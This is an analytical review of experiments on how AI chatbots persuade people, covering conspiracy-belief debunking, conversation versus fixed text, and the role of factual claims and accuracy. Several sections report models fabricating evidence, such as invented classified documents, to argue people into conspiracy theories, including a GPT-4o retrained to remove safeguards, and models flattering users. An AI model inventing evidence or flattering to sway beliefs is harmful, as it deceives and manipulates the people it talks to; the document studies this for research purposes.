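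*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a later study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, gives an idea of how much of the material recurs between conversations. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, and conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief by 16.5%. In his slides, Rand summarizes what the model told people in about three points per theory. To those who doubted the Holocaust, for example, it cited the Nazis' own records, the agreement between census figures and transport logs, and the fact that a leading Jewish historian had argued for a lower death toll than the usual one, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to inflate it. A leaflet could contain all of these points, so the model's advantage would be in picking the relevant one and answering the person's reply.

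### When nobody has written the rebuttals yet

If the model relies on published rebuttals, it should do worse on events too recent to have any. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this twice, in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and shortly after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments, described in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, included 1,514 adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of the events. One group talked with a Google Gemini model for at least five rounds, another read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information, and a control group discussed cats and dogs.

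The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the control group, around half the effect for long-established theories. One would expect a smaller effect if much of it comes from ready-made rebuttals. But the models, participants and beliefs also differed, and people may hold a three-day-old theory differently from one they have believed for twenty years.

The conversation was still five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. When solid information was scarce, the model warned against jumping to conclusions and encouraged participants to question their own evidence, and it used more facts when more information was available. The study's earlier preprint, which covered only the first event, attributes the effect to critical thinking and caution as well as factual rebuttal. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, participants who had talked with the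 model were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

This seems to conflict with the finding that persuasion without counterevidence has no effect. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* also seems to conflict with it, because its chatbot only prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they held it less firmly afterwards. These results are probably compatible because a reason for doubt need not be a new fact. If someone's evidence is an anonymous post, pointing out that nobody yet knows the gunman's motive gives them a good reason to be less sure, but the model must first identify what their evidence is. General cautions like this are even older than the rebuttals about 9/11, so they add to the evidence that the model persuades by choosing arguments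 that fit what the person believes and why, but they don't support the idea that it persuades with new arguments.

### Does the messenger have to be a machine?

People might accept corrections from an AI because they see it as neutral or exceptionally knowledgeable. Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people. As Rand describes it, they told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a more human way.

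Neither change made a significant difference. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, strongly favored the hypothesis of no difference. Rand concludes that a human with the same facts would probably do just as well, if any human could produce them on demand.

However, the experiment compared two credible sources, so it does not show that credibility is unimportant. In the 2024 paper, participants with more trust in generative AI and in institutions changed their minds more, which suggests that credibility matters. Someone who reads that burning fuel halves the strength of steel can rarely check the claim, so they have to decide whether it sounds right and whether to believe its source.

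### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

If the arguments were convincing because they were accurate, a model should struggle to argue for a false conspiracy theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to each name a theory they were uncertain about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it.

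The first of their three experiments used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.7 when it argued in favor, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. No control group had an unrelated conversation, so these figures are before-and-after changes and not strict measures of persuasion. Still, the two groups moved about 26 points apart, which answering the same question twice cannot explain.

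Ordinary GPT-4o had nearly the same effects in the second experiment, lowering belief by 12.9 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory and raising it by 11.9 points when it argued for one. It also argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, so the extra training did not create the new ability.

One participant in the first experiment was asked about the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the model told them about supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests that had found barium and aluminum in the air. On average, participants rated the model that argued for the theory higher than the one that argued against it, both for new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments. A model can easily give people new information by inventing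 evidence, since they can't have heard it before.

Given this experiment, it is more accurate to say that specific, relevant and plausible claims persuade people than to say that facts do. Participants in a short conversation often cannot tell which claims are true. The result in *Just the facts* when counterevidence was removed fits this explanation as well as it fits the one based on facts, because the instruction removed everything that looked like evidence.

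In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and it became much less able to raise belief in conspiracy theories. A model limited to accurate arguments can offer many against the claim that the Moon landing was faked, but very few for it. Truth seems to matter here mainly because it limits how many good arguments each side has, and much less because it makes a given argument more convincing to the reader.

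In the first experiment, debunking was also more likely to produce large shifts in belief. It moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguments for the theory moved 8% that far and more often produced small shifts. Perhaps a decisive rebuttal can convince people that a theory is false, while even strong-looking evidence for a theory leaves room for doubt.

The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. Participants who had heard the AI argue for a theory later learned that it had misled them and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Belief dropped by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Because the correction came last and participants knew the first model had deceived them, this result does not show that true arguments beat false ones on equal terms.

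The 2024 study includes a very small natural test of the same idea. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on human subjects. The model had instructions to argue against these too, and belief in them did not fall. With so few people, the estimate ranged from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52, though it differed significantly from the result for other theories. This is at least consistent with the model doing badly when it has no good rebuttal.

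### Most participants still believed afterwards

In the first study of 2024, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three quarters of the treated group therefore still leaned toward their theory or were undecided. The published percentages imply that the average treated participant started a little above 80 and finished at about 65, between "uncertain" and "probably true".

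In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, University of Kent psychologist Robbie Sutton calls the study an important step forward. But he argues that it doesn't undermine the psychological theories, because people still have the longings that drew them to their beliefs. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves the eater hungry.

The researchers describe a meaningful and lasting shift among a meaningful share of committed believers, but do not claim to have converted everybody. They accept that needs and motives may still play some part, but argue that if people's needs made them immune to evidence, their beliefs should not have changed at all. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided that it relates to what people believe.

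The follow-up data favor the authors' view over Sutton's. If a theory meets a psychological need that the conversation doesn't address, belief should return, or people should turn to another theory. Two months later, belief in the original theory had not recovered, and belief in other theories was still lower than before. Sutton's view fits better with the finding that people for whom the theory mattered most changed their beliefs least. None of these studies measured the needs themselves, and the participants were survey-takers who had agreed to talk to a chatbot, not activists who organize their lives around a theory.

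## Does a conversation persuade more than a fixed text?

A model that persuades by adapting to people should lose much of its effect when it has to make its whole case in one fixed text, because readers cannot raise objections and get answers.

### Nine minutes against 200 words

Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversation with fixed text in two of their British experiments. Some participants read a persuasive text of about 200 words, which GPT-4o wrote in the first study and GPT-4.5 in the third. Others had a conversation with the same model. The GPT-4o conversation moved people 2.94 percentage points further than the text, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 percentage points, or 52%. Both differences were statistically significant (p < .001).

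These figures imply that the text alone moved people by about 7 percentage points in both studies (2.94 / 0.41 and 3.60 / 0.52). So a text that takes about a minute to read had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes.

This is strong evidence that the two treatments differ in effect, but much weaker evidence about why. Hackenburg and colleagues call it conclusive and see it as support for theories in which conversation is a uniquely persuasive format. But the model sent about seven messages in an average conversation, so it wrote more than the static text contained unless those messages averaged under 30 words. Participants in the conversation also spent far longer thinking about the policy and had to put their own views into words. Any of these differences could have produced the extra 3 pp without the model adapting to anyone.

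Additional claims may not explain the whole gap. Across the team's prompts, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion, so a gain of 3 pp would take about ten more claims than the fixed text had, and the average conversation had only 5.6 in total. But that average includes weak models as well as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and a longer exchange has room for examples and explanations that don't count as claims.

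### Experiments in which one message did as well

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to persuade more than fixed text but found no clear advantage. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with American adults, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on how far teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position, or for one side if the participant was neutral.

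Each experiment had four persuasive treatments, with roughly 300 people in each:

- a generic message
- a message that GPT-4 tailored to the participant's background, including age, religion, income and party
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 had the same background information and argued its case directly
- a six-turn motivational interview, a counseling technique that uses questions to get people to voice their own reasons for changing

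The control groups read or chatted about board games.

The two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The fairest test of format is to compare the tailored message with the direct conversation, because GPT-4 had information about the participant's background in both.

The motivational interview, which Argyle and colleagues had expected to work best, was often the weakest treatment. On immigration it had no reliable effect on attitudes. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments in these interviews, so they were close to a test of interaction without arguments. They did shift attitudes on education, which suggests that talking through one's own reasons can have some effect. Still, the results resemble those from conspiracy debunking, where GPT-4 was much less effective when it could not present counterevidence.

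Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the treatments made similar arguments. They had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence everything each participant read, and the summaries overlapped heavily across treatments. This is good evidence that the main argument stayed the same, but it does not show that people saw the same number of arguments. The article also does not describe matching the treatments for length.

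The conflict with the British result is smaller than it looks. The American treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, so the conversations had less time to gain an advantage. The effects were also smaller, at 2.5 to 4 pp. If conversation increased them by 41% to 52%, as in Britain, the gain would be only 1 to 2 pp, and Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 pp. Their results are evidence against a 3 pp advantage for short conversations, but they are compatible with the same proportional advantage as in Britain.

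A second experiment in *Just the facts* compared a dialogue with a single message for debunking conspiracy beliefs. With GPT-5.2 as the persuader, 336 believers had the usual debunking dialogue, 364 read one message that the model tailored to them, and 203 chatted about something unrelated. The debunking effect persisted when a message replaced the dialogue, as it had in the first experiment when replies were about half the usual length.

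Believers in this experiment explained their theory and their evidence before the model wrote anything, so it could tailor its single message to answer the reason that mattered most to them. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, a fact sheet that was the same for everybody did far worse than a conversation. Together, the results suggest that a text has to address the believer's own reasons, but that the exchange doesn't have to continue after that. However, the experiments used different models and theories, and none of them compared a tailored message with an untailored one.

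### Health advice as a harder comparison

Health researchers have compared chatbots with texts that experts wrote carefully, a tougher standard than a 200-word message. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The parents' children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and other cancers, but had not had it as far as the parents knew.

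Parents in one group read their own government's material, which was 589 to 680 words long. Two groups talked to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot wrote 821 words on average in its default style and 373 in a more conversational style limited to three sentences per message. Everyone in these groups had to spend at least three minutes on the material or the chat.

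| Treatment | Average words | Rise in intention to vaccinate, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 589–680, depending on country | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) |
| Chatbot, default style | 821 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 373 | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) |

These increases are relative to a control group that received no message. After 45 days, the parents who had read the government material still had somewhat stronger intentions to vaccinate, while the chatbot groups no longer differed from the control group. No treatment increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination. The British political conversations had more durable effects, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remaining a month later.

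This trial varied who wrote the material as well as its format, so it cannot isolate the value of interaction. But the default chatbot gave parents more text than the leaflet, could answer questions and knew each parent's main objection, and there is no sign that any of this gave it an advantage. Parents were also less likely to finish the survey if they had to talk to a chatbot (81% against 87% for the leaflet). Sehgal and colleagues used statistics to estimate the missing answers, which helps only if the answers they had were a good guide to the missing ones.

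*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trial that used GPT-4.1 for both formats. The participants were 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. The model either wrote them one message or talked to them in the style of a motivational interview, tailoring both to details such as age and gender. Compared with no message, the conversation raised people's stated likelihood of taking a stool test by 13.8 points out of 100, the single message by 12.9, and expert-written material by 7.5. For colonoscopy, neither AI format beat the expert-written material.

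The researchers tested whether the conversation and the message were equivalent and could not establish it for either outcome, so the small gap between them does not show that they work equally well. For the stool test, the 90% interval runs from 3.1 points in favor of the message to 4.8 in favor of the conversation, which includes a 3-point advantage for conversation like the one in Britain. For colonoscopy, the interval excludes an advantage that large, because it extends only to 1.9 points in favor of the conversation.

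The paper describes the treatments as standardized for length, but reports that the chatbot's text was longer, at 1,226 words on average. People also spent three minutes more on the conversation than on the message. The extra material or attention should have made the conversation more persuasive, so the lack of a detectable advantage is more informative. However, the chatbot was not a very good interviewer. It taught people something in 65% of its turns and invited them to take another perspective in about 1%. A model that planned its questions better might have persuaded people more.

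### A design that would separate length from interaction

Psychologists sometimes use a "yoked" control group, in which each person receives exactly what another participant's behavior produced. In a persuasion experiment, one participant would discuss net zero with a model while software saved the model's messages. A second participant, with a similar starting score, would then read those messages at the same pace. A third would read the usual 200-word text.

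Suppose the live conversation moved people 10 points, the borrowed messages 8 and the short text 7. The increase from 7 to 8 would come from having more to read, and the increase from 8 to 10 would come from taking part, which includes both getting relevant answers and being able to reply.

The test is more informative if researchers choose whose conversation the messages come from. If a woman who worries about heating bills reads messages the model wrote to another person with the same worry, she still gets relevant arguments and loses only the answers to her own follow-up points. If she reads messages it wrote to a man who dislikes wind turbines, she loses the relevance too. The difference in persuasion between these two cases would measure the value of selecting arguments to fit her worry, with length and claims held roughly constant.

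Reading someone else's chat feels different from having one, which makes the two hard to compare. Researchers could let the yoked participant type replies and send the next saved message regardless, but people would soon notice that their replies were being ignored, and irritation alone could reduce persuasion. A plain text with the same claims avoids this problem but removes the conversational format. Researchers would probably need to test both versions to get a clear answer.

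The experiment would also have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where δ is the difference and σ is the spread in final scores that starting scores don't explain. In the screening trial, σ was about 20 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would therefore take some 1,600 people per group. The trial had about 220 in each of its AI groups, enough to detect a difference of 5 or 6 points.

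None of the experiments above included a yoked group. The screening trial comes closest, because the same model wrote both versions with the same kind of tailoring, but participants still read very different amounts.

### When beliefs move during a conversation

Another test is whether people's beliefs keep changing as the conversation continues, as they should if the model's later answers account for much of the persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 argued against each participant's starting view, and participants rated the proposition again after every message.

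The analysis of how beliefs developed covers 84 of the 255 conversations. In 44 of these 84, people's beliefs hardly moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on a 100-point scale. In the other 40, they ended an average of 44 points closer. These people's beliefs moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled.

The two groups may not be distinct, because the researchers used a clustering algorithm, which will divide people into groups even when they lie along a continuum. They acknowledge that the division depends largely on how much people's ratings moved in total. Rating the same proposition after every message may also make people try to be consistent. The comparison group that chatted about something else had only nine people, too few to show how much ratings vary without persuasion.

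If the early jump is typical, it would help explain why one good message can persuade nearly as well as a dialogue. The model may use its best arguments first, so its opening message alone would produce most of the change. But the later messages could still keep people from returning fully to their original beliefs. Showing some participants only the opening message and measuring their beliefs at the same intervals would test this.

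The researchers also rated GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in a group of 32 people and in 750 of the debates that Salvi and colleagues had collected. Logical appeals had no clear association with persuasion in either set. This counts slightly against the view that persuasion comes entirely from evidence, although a rating from 0 to 2 for how logical a message sounds is a poor measure of how much information it contains.

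Tests like these would be much cheaper with simulated participants, which developers could also use to train models to persuade. The simplest simulated participant is a language model told to play a person who holds a certain view. The researchers built a more structured one that keeps a small network of related beliefs. For instance, someone who thinks short videos damage attention is more likely to agree that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, and the program treats each claim as evidence that strengthens or weakens particular beliefs. A language model then writes the participant's reply.

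GPT-5.4 rated the structured simulation about as humanlike as real participants (81 against 80 out of 100), while the plain one scored 65. In a tougher test, the persuader only repeated at every turn that the proposition was true, or that it was false. This moved the plain simulated participants an average of 7.6 points more than GPT-5's actual arguments did. In one example about internet censorship, the simulated belief ended at 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments and at 92 after the repeated sentence. The structured simulation did better, because its beliefs moved less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments.

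It was harder to judge how well the simulations predicted what real people would do. The researchers tested this on one proposition, with data from 76 people, and the structured and plain simulations had almost the same average error (0.143 and 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 1). Simulated participants therefore cannot yet replace people in comparisons of conversation with text, where the difference is only a few points.

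### Conversations with no instruction to persuade

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary chatbot use, where the chatbot usually has no instructions to change the user's mind. In the study, 616 British adults rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, averaging about ten minutes. The control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

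Some versions of GPT-4o were told to maintain one of the two positions if it was tenable, but none were told to persuade. Relative to the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, 0.38 points toward "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one, and 0.37 points toward "not far enough" when it was assigned neither. On a 100-point scale these shifts would be 9.6, 3.8 and 3.7 points. The largest is about the size of the average effect in the British text experiments, where the models were trying to persuade.

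The experiment had no written or static version, so it does not show that speech is more persuasive than text or that conversation is more persuasive than reading. It also covered only one topic, which has strong social norms, and some participants may have given a more socially acceptable answer after talking about it. But it shows that a model can shift opinions in a conversation without any strategy in its prompt.

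The transcripts help explain why one side did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, coded them, and its coding agreed well with that of human coders. GPT-4o gave new evidence in 98% of the conversations in which it argued "not far enough" and in 88% of those in which it argued "too far". It addressed the participant's own reasons in 85% of the "not far enough" conversations and 52% of the "too far" ones. When it argued "too far" to people who disagreed, it addressed their reasons only about a quarter of the time, and it hedged and changed the subject more often.

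Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o argues better for positions that match the leanings it acquired in training, though they accept that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". Either way, how well it responded to people depended on which side it was arguing. A model can only give a fitting reply if it has one, so it may seem attentive on one topic and evasive on another even if its conversational skill is the same.

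Flattery and the avoidance of open disagreement were common in every version. They had no detectable association with opinion change, but they were associated with higher ratings of the model's persuasiveness. Participants found GPT-4o about equally persuasive on both sides, though it moved their opinions two and a half times as far in one direction as in the other.

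## How much of the effect comes from the amount of information?

In the large British experiments, the best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of factual claims it made. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that supplying information is a key way AI persuades people. If so, a developer could make a model more persuasive mainly by getting it to make more factual claims, and skill at reading people would matter less. But other persuasive features of a conversation may increase along with the number of claims, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the claims cause the persuasion.

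### Eight instructions for persuading someone

The eight strategies that software assigned at random were:

- information: present plenty of good facts and evidence
- deep canvassing: draw out the participant's views and listen to them before arguing
- storytelling: share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative
- norms: show that other people agree, especially people who are similar or important to the participant
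- moral reframing: connect the policy to values the participant already holds
- debate: use a mix of techniques found in debates in the British Parliament
- mega: read descriptions of all the strategies above and use any or none of them
- basic: just be as persuasive as possible

The information prompt worked best, moving people 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. No other prompt beat the basic one by more than 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than it.

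Campaigners developed deep canvassing for doorstep conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2016 field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, which found that such conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. Of the eight strategies, this one depends most on listening, so a model that was good at adapting to people should have benefited from it, but the models were more persuasive when they were given no strategy.

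Lack of time may be part of the reason. In an average chat of seven turns, a model that spends three of them asking questions has only four left for arguments. A participant who leaves after two turns may not see any. The result is therefore good evidence that listening did not make these models more persuasive in a short text chat, but weaker evidence about longer conversations.

The mega prompt was at least 0.9 pp less persuasive than the information prompt, which recommends the same approach for everyone. This is evidence against models being skilled at choosing a strategy for each person, because the mega prompt should have suited a model with that skill. The comparison doesn't test whether models are good at choosing facts to suit the participant, since they can do that with the information prompt too.

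### How the researchers counted and checked claims

GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from 668,823 messages written by the persuading models. A figure for British wind farms' electricity output last year would count, but an appeal to our duty to our grandchildren would not. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims, or 0.70 per message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

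To test this procedure, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. This is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from one model, and the team chose them so that the number of claims ranged evenly from 0 to 10. That spread makes agreement look better than it would among ordinary messages, which averaged less than one claim each.

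Despite its name, "information density" here is a count per conversation, not a rate per word. A model that writes twice as much in the same style has twice the information density.

Newer models may make more claims without special encouragement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same persuasion prompt with a newer model on 60 of the issues from the British study and found 2.01 claims per message, almost three times the British study's average. The comparison was not controlled, and the British average includes many small, weak models.

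### What a slope of 0.30 can explain

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each prompt in each of four sets of conversations. They then estimated how the two averages were related. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, but the data don't show how reliably. The correlation, which measures how closely the averages follow a straight line, was 0.76. Its interval runs from 0.05 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (a nearly perfect one), partly because there were only eight prompts to compare.

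A broader analysis compared all the experimental conditions, which also differed in model, training and personalization. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% when the analysis included only models with their developers' own post-training. The 44% figure doesn't mean that facts produced 44% of the effect of a typical conversation.

The slope does fairly well at predicting the most extreme results. The researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations that it expected to be most persuasive. These contained 22.1 claims on average, compared with 5.6 in the average condition, so the slope predicts a difference of

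(22.1 − 5.6) × 0.30 ≈ 5.0 pp

The actual difference was 15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5 percentage points, so the number of claims could account for about three quarters of it. This isn't an independent test, because the slope was estimated largely from the same experiments.

By the same arithmetic, the 5.6 claims in an average conversation would contribute only about 1.7 pp (5.6 × 0.30) of its 9.4 pp effect. The other 7.7 pp would have to come from something else. By this estimate, the amount of information explains little of the average conversation's effect, even though it explains much of why some conversations persuade more than others.

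That conclusion assumes that each claim adds the same amount, but the first few may well add more than later ones. In their 2026 contests with human persuaders, the team used the logarithm of the claim count, which allows for this because going from one claim to two then adds as much as going from ten to twenty. If the effect follows that pattern, a straight line underestimates what the first few facts contribute. An experiment that removes the facts could test this.

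### Prompts change more than the number of claims

Because the prompts were randomly assigned, they caused the differences in the number of claims and in persuasion. But an instruction to provide evidence may also change a reply's length and how authoritative it seems, so the claims may not have caused the persuasion.

Suppose that persuasion depends on claims and on one other feature, such as the amount of explanation:

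persuasion = β × claims + γ × explanation

Here β is the true value of a claim and γ the value of a word of explanation. If each additional claim comes with d more words of explanation, the slope across prompts will be

β + γ × d

If each claim adds 0.10 percentage points of persuasion, each word of explanation adds 0.01, and each claim comes with 20 words of explanation, then persuasion rises by 0.10 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.30 points per claim. A developer who relied on that figure and added statistics without explanation would get only a third of the expected gain.

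The British data suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Selecting replies with a reward model made the open models 2.32 pp more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. Based on the slope, those extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp. The reward model may have selected for better claims, or for qualities unrelated to claims.

People's trust in the source may also affect how persuasive a model is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and varied how politically biased it appeared. ChatGPT persuaded people less when it seemed biased. If a steady supply of facts makes a model look expert or impartial, some of the 0.30 pp comes from that impression and not from the facts themselves.

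### Taking the facts away

The most direct test is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which had models argue for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. An early draft, which covered only American experiments, scored conversations on 27 persuasion strategies and checked which ones went with larger changes of opinion.

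In the peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objects that this evidence is only correlational and asks for an experiment that assigns strategies at random. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who also reviewed the draft, point out that the prompts had told the models to be polite and factual, so it is not surprising that they were.

The revised paper added experiments in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118) that randomly assigned strategies. Participants chose the issue they cared about most, explained their views on it, and talked with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In each country, some participants talked with a model instructed not to use facts.

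Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how far apart people ended up depending on which candidate their model supported. Since the models moved people in opposite directions, these gaps are about twice the shift that either model produced. Halving them allows a rough comparison with the British results.

| Country | Gap with the normal prompt | Gap without facts | Reduction (95% interval) |
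|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 points (2.5 to 9.3) |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.8) |

The effect fell by 59% in Canada and by 78% in Poland (Science in Poland also reports the 78% figure). These drops are much larger than the British slope implies for an average conversation. They are more consistent with *Just the facts*, where GPT-4 had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs when it didn't use counterevidence.

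However, besides facts, the no-facts prompt banned counterevidence, critical thinking and all other strategies based on reasons, and it left out the normal prompt's instruction to address concerns and counterarguments. Under this prompt, one model compared Mark Carney to an experienced captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a skilled gardener. Other models coded the conversations and found fewer facts, but also fewer attempts to anticipate objections or get people to think the issue through.

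The experiment kept the model from giving reasons, which also took away much of its ability to answer the other person's reasons. Some of the lost persuasion may therefore come from worse replies rather than fewer facts. A cleaner experiment would still let the model reason and answer objections.

Analogies and encouragement still had some effect in Canada, where each model moved preferences by 2.0 to 2.5 points without facts, compared with about 5 points normally. In Poland, the model that supported Karol Nawrocki had no significant effect without facts, and his supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent. Perhaps they inferred from the vague praise that there was little specific to say in his favor.

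A further group in Poland helps answer Nai and Vargiu's objection. For this group, Lin and colleagues removed the style instructions, including the one to be factual, but still gave the model the participant's views. The model used much the same strategies as before, apart from telling fewer stories, so its reliance on facts was not just a result of being told to use them. The gap between the candidates narrowed by only 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant (the interval runs from a loss of 6.3 to a gain of 2.7).

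Information may affect people's behavior less than their opinions. Without facts, the model's effect on Canadians' intention to vote for Pierre Poilievre fell from 9.8 to 2.9 percentage points, but the reductions for Carney and for both Polish candidates in the first round were not statistically significant. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured behavior such as signing a petition, a prompt to provide information about the issue was among the most effective at changing attitudes and the least effective at changing behavior. How much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85) but not with behavior change (−0.16). Most persuasion experiments measure only opinions, so they may overstate how much information matters for getting people to act.

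### Do the claims have to be true?

In the British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate by the researchers' standard. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. For the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the August 2024 release, but its overall accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower.

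Larger models were more accurate when they all had the same chat tuning, but this pattern did not hold among the leading commercial models. In the second study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

These shares work out to about 4.7 accurate claims and 0.9 inaccurate ones in an average conversation, and about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations. The most persuasive conversations had about seven times as many false claims, but most of the additional claims were still true. The false claims might have made these conversations more persuasive, or they might be a side effect of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably recall.

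To test whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result gives no sign that fabrication helps, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more in every 40 claims.

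Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three studies. The inaccuracy therefore looks more like a side effect than a cause of persuasion. But false claims were not necessarily less persuasive than true ones, since GPT-4o argued people into conspiracy theories with invented evidence.

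In the American election experiment, the models that supported Donald Trump made more inaccurate statements than those that supported Kamala Harris, but they were not more persuasive. Intentions to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after conversations with a pro-Trump model, and intentions to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after conversations with a pro-Harris model. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

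Participants may have been unusually willing to believe what they read. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, but the American instructions described it as neutral and non-judgmental. If perceived bias weakens persuasion, that description probably made the AI more persuasive for both sides.

### Would the same facts work on anyone?

Even if persuasion depends on facts, a model may still need to choose the right ones for each person. Lin and colleagues tested this in another part of the Polish experiment. They withheld the participant's views from the model at the start and told it to give general reasons that would appeal to a broad audience. The model could briefly acknowledge what the participant had just written, but was told not to tailor its arguments to the person's concerns or questions, or adjust its tone or content to their reactions.

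This is close to fixed delivery in a live conversation. It is a stronger test than the British personalization experiments, in which the model could always adapt to what the participant typed. For example, one of the Polish models praised Rafał Trzaskowski's record as mayor of Warsaw and his support for EU membership, points it could have made to almost any voter.

The gap between the candidates was 8.4 points with these generic arguments and 9.9 points with the normal prompt. The 1.6-point loss was not statistically significant, but the interval runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9. Tailoring may therefore have accounted for very little of the effect or more than half of it.

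The comparison between generic facts and tailored arguments without facts is more precise. The gap was 8.4 points with generic facts and 2.2 with tailored arguments. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points for this difference of about 6 points. In this experiment, having facts and reasons to offer mattered more than knowing whom the model was talking to, which favors fixed delivery over planned interaction.

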